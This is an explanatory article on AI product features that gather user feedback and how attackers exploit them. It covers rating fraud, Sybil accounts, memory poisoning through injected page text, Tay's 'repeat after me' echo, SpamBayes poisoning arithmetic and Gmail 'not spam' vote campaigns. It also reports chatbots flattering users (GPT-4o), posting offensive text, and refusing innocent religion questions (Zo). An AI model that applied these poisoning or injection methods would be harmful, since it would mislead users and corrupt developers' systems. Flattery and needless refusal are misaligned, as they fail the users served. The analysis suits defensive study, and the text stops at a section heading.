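# Product features that collect training data and the attacks they allow

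## What are data-collection features, and how can they be attacked?

A data-collection feature is a part of an AI product that gathers feedback, corrections or examples from users so that the developer can improve or adapt the system. Examples include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, correction forms, report buttons, commands for teaching a chatbot new replies, and notes that an assistant keeps about its users. These features all take in material from people the developer does not know, so they are part of the product's attack surface, which is the set of points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it.

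A thumbs-down in ChatGPT shows only that the user disliked an answer. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Business accounts are excluded unless they opt in. Google has a similar rule for its Gemini chatbot. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files and material from connected apps.

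### From the button to the next model

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary user chooses the prompt and the vote in that record, but the model writes the answer. The user can still influence the answer, because a prompt can ask for a particular sentence.

The developer then stores the record. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, keeps the whole related conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it (*Is my data used for model training?*). Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Outsiders can no longer influence the record at this stage. Separating records from users' identities protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to find everything one attacker submitted if the developer becomes suspicious only later.

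Developers then filter the data they collect. OpenAI says that for its GPT-5.6 models it filters data for quality, reduces the personal information in it, and runs safety classifiers, which are models that detect harmful or sensitive material. Such filters could well miss a polite conversation containing one false statement about a company, because it is neither private nor obviously harmful. Some developers filter less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users attached to answers from its Meta AI chatbot. Because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, the team tried to filter out examples that would teach the model to stop refusing. This helped only marginally, so the team did without major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data, and relied on a separate safety score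 later in training.

Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats. They judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. A reviewer may catch a planted falsehood if it looks false, but the outsider has chosen the conversation that the reviewer is reading. Meta labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, without relying on a reviewer's judgement.

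Training has two broad stages, according to Anthropic's notice on the subject. In pre-training, a model processes very large amounts of text until it can predict the next word well. Post-training makes the model more useful and safer, using example answers and people's judgements of the model's own answers. User ratings can be one source of these judgements. OpenAI takes human feedback from paid trainers, employees, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) and users whose settings allow it.

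Developers can use ratings to change a model's behaviour through preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Some methods train the model directly on the ratings. Others first train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model can then score any number of practice answers that no user has seen, and the developer uses those scores to train the first model.

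Meta's project shows why a developer might want such a feature. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a small model to estimate the chance that an answer would get one. During post-training, the main model wrote four candidate answers at a time, and the team used the selected one to update it. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety also influenced this training, with equal or larger weight. The rarity of hearts also helps attackers, because someone who put a heart on every answer would leave as many hearts as a thousand average users who each chatted the same amount.

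The developer tests the candidate model before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on sessions with experts, then tries the model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other measures. Ratings can therefore influence both how the model is shaped and whether it is released.

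The conversation usually affects a later model than the one that gave the poor answer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra was not trained on interactions with Astra itself, but was trained on interactions with other OpenAI products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The delay can be short, since the newest training data of any kind dated from 6 August 2026 and the model went on the EU market on 3 September.

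### The main features

An echo command makes a chatbot repeat whatever the user types. It becomes part of data collection only when the chatbot also learns from its conversations, as Microsoft intended its Twitter chatbot Tay to do in 2016.

A teaching command lets users set a chatbot's replies in advance. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot app that dates from 2002, had a "teach" function in which a user entered some text and the reply SimSimi should give when someone else typed it. According to the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*, school pupils who typed in their own names got abusive replies, and Thailand banned the app in 2012 after users taught it to insult the country's political leaders. Teaching such replies took no technical skill. According to Webwise's *Explained*, an Irish online-safety guide, users could flag a reply as bullying or sexually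 explicit, and a "Name Protect Tool" stopped others from teaching the app replies about a name. The tool helped only people who knew of the app and had entered their names.

Ratings, such as a thumb, an emoji or a vote, take less effort from the user. Developers can also do without ratings and use implicit feedback, which they infer from what people do, such as accepting a suggestion or rephrasing a question. *WildReward* (2026), which describes reward models built from ordinary conversations, counts "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" as approval of the previous answer. It counts "Okay, next question." as neutral, unless the answer itself is good or bad enough to change the label. So a stranger can give positive feedback by sounding pleased, even if the developer has removed the rating buttons.

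Corrections and reports carry more content than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A correction supplies the answer the user thinks is right, which leaves more room for a false claim. With a report, the user asks the developer or an automated system to act on something they object to, which may lead to its removal.

Assistant memory is a set of notes about a user or past tasks that an assistant stores and rereads in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves details that users ask it to remember and some that it picks out itself. Depending on the plan and region, it can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Other people write most of the email in an inbox, so the assistant may read text that the account holder didn't write.

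### Reply, stored note, trained change

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when they occur in a system's life. This helps distinguish what a chatbot has learned from what it has only repeated, which people often confuse. For example, if a user types a false claim that a restaurant failed its hygiene inspection and the chatbot repeats it, people may say the chatbot "learned" the claim when it may only have repeated it.

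The chatbot may repeat the claim immediately. This affects whoever sees the reply, one person in a private chat or possibly thousands if the chatbot posts in public. The operator can delete the post and disable the command that produced it. The operator can't delete people's screenshots, but the system itself is unchanged.

The system may instead store the claim and later add it as text to the model's input in another conversation. This does not change the model either. How many people the claim can reach depends on who shares the store. A ChatGPT memory follows one account, while a reply taught to SimSimi could reach anyone who typed the matching words. Deleting the entry undoes the effect only if someone finds every copy. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared, and to remove it from files and connected apps. The option "Don't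 mention this again" does not delete the source. SimSimi's operator went further and suspended the service in the Republic of Ireland, with the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", according to the BBC's *SimSimi*.

Training on the claim, however, can change the model for everyone who uses it, including people who have never pressed a rating button. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts slightly to reflect patterns in the data. The model has no entry for the restaurant that an engineer could look up and erase. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove its effect from finished models or from training runs already under way. The developer can train again without the bad examples or go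 back to an earlier model. OpenAI went back to an earlier version in April 2025, after an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Going back also discards whatever was good in the update, and it is possible only if someone has noticed the fault and an unaffected version exists.

One false claim can pass through all of these stages. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on information that ChatGPT remembers, and rating a chat can also lead to its use in training. A single sentence among millions of examples would probably change nothing, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect on other people has to supply many examples or choose them well.

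### Data poisoning and prompt injection

Supplying such examples is called data poisoning, which means placing false or harmful examples in a model's training data to change how it behaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that come from the attacker. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, covers data from every stage of training and embedding data, the numerical form in which many systems index documents for search.

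An attacker can poison training data without writing any false text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that learns from star ratings which flight providers its users prefer. An attacker with a network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever the assistant picks an expensive scam provider and one star when it picks an honest one. Over time, the assistant learns to favour the scam provider. This is also a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many fake accounts to look like many independent users.

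Prompt injection does not require training the model. It is text in a link, page or file that a model wrongly follows as if it were the user's instruction. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly to include hostile instructions that a user types directly. The narrower case is more troubling for data-collection features because someone else wrote the text and the user is the victim. An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but if it gets the assistant to save a false fact or an unwanted instruction, the attacker's text can affect later conversations that don't involve the original page. This is called memory poisoning.

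### What counts as a data-collection feature

A data-collection feature is any part of a product that invites or accepts input from users, where the developer or the product uses that input to improve or adapt the system. Rating buttons clearly qualify because their purpose is to gather data. Memory also qualifies, although it exists mainly to serve the user and supplies training data only as a by-product. A developer therefore gives up more by removing memory, because people who rely on it would notice the same day, while most people would hardly miss a thumbs-down button.

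Poisoned web pages that a crawler collects for pre-training fall outside this subject because no product feature collected them, though they may also make a model repeat a falsehood. OpenAI and Anthropic both list crawled material separately from user data when they disclose their training sources. However, if a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and hidden text on that page makes the assistant save a false note to its memory, the attack falls within the subject because the lasting harm comes through the memory feature.

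## What happened to Microsoft's Tay?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. There is very little evidence that Tay learned anything from Twitter users, although the usual account is that they taught it to talk like that. There is plenty of evidence that they abused it.

### One day online

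According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft first trained Tay on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians, and gave it the slang of a teenage girl. It was then supposed to learn more language from the people it talked to. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Tay would also record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, according to Fortune (2016).

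These plans don't show that Tay's own model was changing while it was online, since Microsoft could have used the conversations only for stored notes or for a later system. A Microsoft spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", according to a news report quoted in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer on the blog flyingpenguin.

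Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people go to provoke others. For nearly six hours its users sent Tay abuse more or less at random. Some of the replies amused them, but Thomas saw no sign that they had corrupted the chatbot. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan, with a demonstration.

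Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. At about 100 a minute, there were far too many for staff to read before they appeared. Microsoft then spent hours deleting the worst of them, including a call for genocide, according to a Washington Post report kept in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Microsoft had to remove them, but this made it harder for outsiders to check what a user had typed just before each one.

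Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and Microsoft soon took it offline again.

### What Microsoft admitted

Microsoft's explanation changed over the first two days. An early statement, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), linked Tay's responses to its learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a function than a result of learning.

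Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave the fullest account on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets. Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", and had then wanted many more people to talk to Tay because it expected to learn more and the AI to improve "through increased interaction". Lee also argued that AI has to be developed with many people, often in public.

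According to Lee, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for other kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company would keep Tay offline until it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, and his wording leaves it unclear. "This specific attack" suggests a single fault, such as a command that should not have been there, but a security engineer could also use "vulnerability" to describe a system that trained itself on unfiltered messages from strangers.

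### The example of XiaoIce

Microsoft's hopes for Tay came largely from XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. NDTV reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described Tay in his 2019 book *Tools and Weapons* as XiaoIce under a new name for the US market. Lee put XiaoIce's users at 40 million. Fortune's launch report gave a figure of 15 million, who talked to it through the social network Weibo, and GeekWire reported that Smith's book gave six million. These figures may refer to different dates or count users differently.

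XiaoIce was a success on any of these counts. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Smith and his co-author Carol Ann Browne wrote that users typically spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to it about their day, their problems and their hopes. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that people often turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job.

XiaoIce's 40 million users were good evidence that people would enjoy such a chatbot, but poor evidence about what would happen when a group set out to embarrass its maker. People who want comfort don't look for commands that make a chatbot insult someone, so even 40 million of them may never find one. The comparison doesn't explain why XiaoIce fared better, though. XiaoIce also ran on a public social network, so Twitter's publicity can't be the whole reason.

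### "Repeat after me"

The simplest explanation of the offensive tweets is that users dictated them. According to Ottenheimer, an attacker typed "repeat after me", Tay answered that it would do its best, the attacker typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The attacker then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the words. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice, playing it back and claiming that the tape recorder is alive.

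None of this requires learning, since a few lines of ordinary code can copy a user's text into a reply.

Ottenheimer reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones. Ottenheimer doesn't give a count, and describes the published examples as a small, non-random sample. The Verge searched Tay's tweets separately and found that "many" of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Ottenheimer presents this as the same conclusion, but "many" is weaker than "almost always", and The Verge also found offensive replies that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

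In Thomas's timeline, the trouble started when someone found the command, which also supports the dictation account. If abuse had been gradually changing Tay, its replies would probably have worsened over the hours of trolling. The timeline is one person's reading of forum threads and surviving tweets, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the volume of abuse caused the trouble.

Thomas and Ottenheimer both argue that the command was a scripted rule that Microsoft should have removed before launch. Thomas thinks it was too much like an order to have come from a system built for chat, and guesses that developers used it early on to feed Tay text and see what happened. Tay seemed to have other scripted rules, including one for deflecting questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. On this view, Microsoft failed at ordinary software testing.

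In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), Thomas then traced the rule to ALICE, a free chatbot whose rules specify how to reply to what a user types. One public set of rules descended from ALICE has entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and Thomas inferred that Tay used the ALICE library or something like it.

The details of that post undercut its title. In the rules Thomas found, the answer to "repeat after me" is a refusal to "play word games". When Thomas tried a live version of ALICE, it answered the same phrase with three dots. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. So ALICE did not obey the phrase that worked on Tay. At most, the comparison shows that chatbot developers had been writing rules for such requests for years, which makes a leftover rule plausible.

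Ottenheimer nevertheless calls Thomas's work "scientific proof", but Thomas warned readers that the argument was an extrapolation, made without having seen Tay's code or test results. It is not publicly known whether the echo command was a designed feature, let alone one built to collect data. It could have been a game for users, a testing tool or a rule inherited from older software.

When a chatbot repeats a user's words, the reply can help change the model if the user then rates it and the rating goes into training, as in the 2025 experiment by Hilel and colleagues. The accounts of Tay don't describe a step like that.

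### Replies that nobody dictated

The case that Tay learned from users rests on offensive replies it gave without being told to repeat them. In the most famous example, from an otherwise dull conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge found other examples. When users mentioned Bruce Jenner, Tay praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero in one reply and denied she was a real woman in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either statement. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cult" and tweeted "i love feminism now".

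Many writers took such replies as a sign that Tay was learning from the abuse. According to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay at first only repeated what trolls said, but soon "learned" to say such things without a human goading it. IEEE Spectrum gave the same account three years later, with the Gervais reply as its only example.

These examples show that Tay did more than repeat what users dictated, but they don't show that it learned the words from its attackers. A model can produce an offensive sentence on its first day because of what its developer trained it on. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like the normal output of a system drawing on a large body of text, which had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and put them in the wrong place. The same sentence pattern with "religion" and "Jesus" in it would have passed for a clumsy but harmless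 answer.

Smerity.com's *TayAndYou* argues that Tay was toxic before its public release. It says that many of the replies that drew the most attention, whether witty or offensive, were almost exact repeats of older messages, and gives the example of a witty reply that duplicated one from a month earlier. The post also calls it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing while online. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine" and not AI, which would fit a system that looked up old replies. However, one matched example and an anonymous comment are weak evidence, and the worst of the replies that users did not dictate may have had a different origin.

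If this explanation is right, Tay's data-collection features played no part in those replies. The bad text would have entered before launch, in the public data that Microsoft gathered and said it had cleaned and filtered.

Good evidence that users had taught Tay something would be a phrase that attackers introduced after the launch, that was absent from the earlier data, and that Tay later used with someone unconnected to the attackers. Thomas looked for such a phrase. In the first version of the post, Thomas wrote that text dictated to Tay had entered its language system, where it could be reused and remixed. Thomas withdrew that claim in an update after finding no evidence that Tay had used any of the text again.

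Chatbots can go wrong in this way. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Microsoft presumably had similar logs for Tay, and anyone who read them could answer most of the questions that outsiders have argued about since.

### Later accounts

Smith, who was a senior executive at Microsoft at the time, published his book three years after the events. Dazed's *Taylor Swift threatened Microsoft with legal action over racist chatbot* retells his account, in which a "small group of American pranksters" bombarded Tay with racist slurs and lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift objected to the chatbot's name. This agrees with Lee that the attackers were few. It fits both explanations, since people could have bombarded Tay with slurs by dictating them for it to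 repeat or in the hope that it would learn them.

Security specialists may be more likely to meet the case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE files it under "Tay Poisoning" and describes it as a chain of events:

- Attackers reached Tay through Twitter, where it used its conversations as training data.
- They skewed that data towards racist language by means of the "repeat after me" function.
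- Tay's algorithms began to learn the language, and it then repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

This claim is stronger than those in most of the 2016 reports, because it makes the echo command the means of poisoning. It also resembles the claim that Thomas had published and then withdrawn. An earlier version of the entry, preserved on a *Case Studies Page*, describes the poisoned training data but doesn't mention "repeat after me". IEEE Spectrum, which both versions cite, treats the echoes and the learning as separate problems.

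The current entry names Microsoft as the reporter of the case. Microsoft's security teams contributed other cases to the catalogue, so somebody with inside knowledge may have confirmed the account. But the references that MITRE gives for it are Lee's post, the Spectrum article and two incident databases. One of those, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, collects 28 reports from 2016 to 2020, nearly all of them from the press, plus Lee's post. These references mostly describe the events of March 2016, without the logs or technical details that would show whether Tay's training data changed.

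### Did trolls teach Tay?

In most of the documented cases, users dictated text to Tay and it posted the text in public. Tay may also have learned from some users, since Microsoft meant it to learn from conversation and described it as doing so in an early statement. But the published examples don't show this learning, so Tay is weak evidence that users can poison a model through its data-collection features.

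The right fix depends on why Tay posted offensive tweets. Removing the echo command would have stopped the tweets that users dictated, but if the training data was bad from the start, the other offensive tweets would have continued even without the command or the trolls. Microsoft would need to find the attackers' messages among the day's conversations only if Tay had really learned from them. A developer who accepts the usual story that Tay learned from its attackers might put all its effort into screening training data and leave a similar command in its next product.

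Checking each reply just before posting it would have helped, whatever the cause. *TayAndYou* makes this point about swearing and suggests that a filter would have flagged most of the worst cases. Microsoft had filters, but Spokane Public Radio noted that Tay apparently lacked the usual block on words such as "Hitler" and "genocide". Such a block would have stopped the Gervais reply and many dictated ones, but not an insult in ordinary words.

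Blocking topics also has a drawback, as Microsoft found with Tay's successor, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if a user kept pressing, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". This kept Zo away from the subjects that had embarrassed Microsoft, but it also turned away users with innocent questions about religion, like the one about Gervais.

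## How have user reports and corrections been abused?

Developers ask for user reports and corrections in order to keep them, whereas there is little sign that Tay kept anything its users typed. Reports and corrections also give an attacker more control than a rating, which applies to an answer that the model wrote. A spammer who reports their own email as "not spam" supplies both the email and its label in the training data. Someone who corrects a translation writes the sentence that the system may later show to other people.

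### Marking spam as "not spam"

Email providers have long asked users to label their mail, and spammers can benefit when the labels are wrong. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how an early version of Gmail's filter used these labels. Google counted how much spam and how much legitimate mail came from each source, such as an internet address or a domain name. The counts combined automatic classifications with users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Google turned the counts into a reputation score, and the filter immediately treated mail from sources with very low scores as spam. Google also used the clicks to train new filtering rules. A false "Not Spam" click could therefore help a spammer by improving the sender's reputation and by adding a wrong example to the training data.

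Honest users did little to outvote the spammers. According to Taylor and colleagues, many people rarely or never used the "spam" and "not spam" buttons, and many hardly ever checked their spam folder for legitimate mail. Genuine "not spam" clicks were therefore scarce, so each false one probably counted for more. Google also couldn't assume that unreported mail was legitimate, because if fewer than half the recipients reported a new type of spam, most copies of it would have entered the training data as legitimate mail.

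Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. ("Ham" means legitimate mail.) Spammers were using automated programs to send spam from large numbers of hijacked accounts and to vote "not spam" on spam those accounts received. These votes let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method found an estimated 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over, and it wrongly flagged 0.17% of innocent accounts. Even a fraction of that total would be far more accounts than one person could open by hand. The attack works like a Sybil attack, except that many of the accounts once belonged to real people, so a long, ordinary account history doesn't prove that an account's votes are honest.

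Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups also regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that spammers thought the reporting feature worth attacking and that Google could see them doing it, but Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, did not report whether any of the attempts let more spam through. Bursztein advised other developers to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, and to test each new filter against the old one before launch.

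Google still uses the buttons. Kumaran (2022) wrote in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that user feedback is "key" to the filtering, along with the sender's internet address, its domain and whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves. Wen (2024) reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail now had a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware, which reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. That should help Google check reports that a message is spam, but Wen did not mention reports that a message is not spam, which are the ones spammers want to fake.

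### Getting wanted mail blocked

An attacker may also want a filter to block legitimate mail. If it blocks enough, the user will switch it off and see all the spam. A company bidding for a contract might want the customer's filter to block a rival's bid.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could corrupt a spam filter's training without any false labels. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. When the recipient or the filter itself correctly marks them as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

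The target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose a user has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.2, which suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages containing the word then arrive and the user marks them as spam, the score rises to about 0.84. A common word, found in 500 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.2 but rises only to about 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of less common words, such as names, jargon and slang.

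SpamBayes next moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most indicative words into a score for the whole message. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate and one above 0.9 counts as spam. SpamBayes labels anything in between "unsure".

Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam, and added attack messages that each contained 90,000 words common in Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. With 101 of these messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that most people would gain nothing from using the filter at that point.

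The 1% figure understates the attacker's power in the test, though, because the attack messages were very long. When the attacker supplied 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Limiting how many words the provider learned from any one message would have weakened the attack.

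A more precise version of the attack needed less text. The researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, each using words that the attacker guessed would be in the target. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Twenty emails is a small sample, but the method suits the rival bidder, since bids contain predictable names and often follow a template. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a similar plan against the company's own filter. The attacker copies the technical headers of a rival's email, adds obvious spam such as known phishing links, and sends the result to Kaspersky's customers so that the filter learns to quarantine the rival's real mail.

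Attacks aimed at a single email were also harder to stop. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the filter much worse. It caught every word-stuffed message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, it could not detect the messages used in these attacks, because their harm appears only when the targeted email arrives.

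The attacker in these experiments could not control labels, and the filter trained on all the attack mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker whose mail was labeled legitimate might also get spam into people's inboxes. They did not test this, but a false "not spam" click has the same aim.

People also misuse reports to punish others. Bursztein describes a post on a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and says that attackers will exploit any feedback that leads to a penalty. They sometimes give fake likes to an innocent person's photo so that the platform will punish its owner. If a developer removes content as soon as enough people report it, whoever controls the most accounts in effect decides what is removed. Bursztein recommends first checking that the reports are genuine and weighing them with other evidence.

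### Cases where users wrote the content

When users supply text and not just a label, the damage depends largely on how the product screens that text before showing it to other people. SimSimi, the app with the "teach" function, did very little screening. In 2017 Irish pupils used the function to submit insults about their classmates.

A Dublin teacher told the BBC that children were reading very personal remarks about themselves on SimSimi, including things that only their classmates might know. The teacher's son said that a friend's name at first brought up inside jokes, but within a couple of days it brought up something cruel every time. A single entry on SimSimi could hurt someone, whereas spammers need many false reports to change a filter. The app had a setting that turned off "bad words", according to Webwise, but a cruel remark about somebody's weight can be made without any.

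When SimSimi's owner suspended the service in the Republic of Ireland, children in Northern Ireland could still download the app. The company has since kept the shared chatbot, which it calls "Everyone's SimSimi" on its app-store page, where it also tells users that people taught SimSimi all its replies by hand. The company also offers personal versions, each managed by one owner. These should make it easier to identify who is responsible for a reply, but anyone can still teach the shared chatbot.

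Google (2014) announced that people could click a pencil icon in Google Translate, write a better translation and submit it, and that the company planned to incorporate these corrections. According to a reply on Google's help forum, contributions made through its translation community are reviewed, but a few malicious edits get past the review. The reply gives no example, so it is weak evidence that vandals changed anything.

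The best-known suspicious error came in June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, when Google Translate turned "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into a Chinese sentence in which the speaker was happy about it. According to a report carried by Rappler, journalists at the news agency AFP reproduced the error but got a correct translation an hour later. Some users thought the error was deliberate. Google replied that Translate was automatic and used patterns from millions of existing translations.

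Google's reply doesn't rule out tampering, because user suggestions were one of the sources Translate could draw on. But nobody has shown that users caused the error, so the case shouldn't be counted as a successful attack. The system could have made the error without their help. People probably write that they are happy to see something become part of something else much more often than they write that they are sad, and a system that learns from existing text could apply that pattern in the wrong place.

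By March 2024, Google had turned off the Contribute feature. It said its systems had improved so much that it no longer needed the feature, and didn't mention abuse (Google, 2024). Google still collects corrections, though. According to its *Submit Translate feedback*, a user can rate a translation as good or poor, give a reason such as "Wrong gender", and submit an improved version.

reCAPTCHA relied on agreement between strangers. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, and in 2009 reCAPTCHA asked visitors to type two words, one of which it already knew. The known word showed whether the visitor was human. The other came from scanned text that recognition software had failed to read reliably, and the visitor's answer helped to transcribe it. If people consistently gave the same answer, the word could join the known ones.

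In April 2009, people from 4chan were rigging Time magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people, which the forum's founder later won. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that Time added reCAPTCHA to the poll, which immediately shut out their automatic voting programs. The test showed two words, one with a known answer and one without. The group planned to type the known word correctly and enter "penis" for the unknown one, thousands of times. If that became the accepted answer for enough words, their programs could pass the test again. They also liked the idea that the word would appear at random in digitised books for years.

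The plan failed, as Hackaday's *Time's Poll Hacked* also reported, and the group ended up voting by hand. Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, told Music Machinery that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week. The attackers had submitted about 200,000 answers, or 0.05% of one week's total, and would have needed at least 100 times as many to make any progress. The number of false answers was probably lower still, because 200,000 is also roughly the number of votes the group cast by hand after Time added the test, and the group's instructions for fast voting told people to type only the word that looked real.

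Attackers' main problem with reCAPTCHA was that they couldn't choose which word to target, because it sent each unknown word to several people at random. If attackers give one answer in 2,000 and a word needs only two matching answers, the chance that both come from attackers is about one in four million. Spammers can all click "not spam" on the same message, so they don't face these odds.

A commenter on the blog pointed out that the attackers could have chosen a less obvious word, such as "cabbage". Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, replied that the check for offensive words was only one of its filters and that a false result was "essentially impossible" even without that check. The arithmetic supports Maurer and von Ahn, although they were defending their own product. They announced no changes in response. Google bought reCAPTCHA later that year and retired the two-word version in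 2018.

A request by Elon Musk in June 2025 invited false material much more openly. Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, asked users of the social network X to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, the plan was to have a new version of Grok rewrite that corpus, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result.

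Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that the replies included Holocaust denial. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found replies claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained on any of the replies or changed its plan because of them.

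Some of these people may have wanted to sabotage Grok, but others presumably believed what they wrote and thought they were helping. Checks for fake accounts or coordinated posting would not catch a real person who sincerely submits a falsehood. xAI would have had to check whether the claims were true, which was harder because it had asked for statements that most people would dispute.

Grok posted offensive messages on 8 July, less than three weeks later, but xAI attributed them to the written instructions it had given the chatbot (explanation reproduced in Willison, 2025). xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. In one, the company had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and in another it had told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Operators can change such instructions without retraining a model, so the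 July messages are not evidence that the submitted "facts" had reached Grok's training data.

### Flagged conversations that leak data

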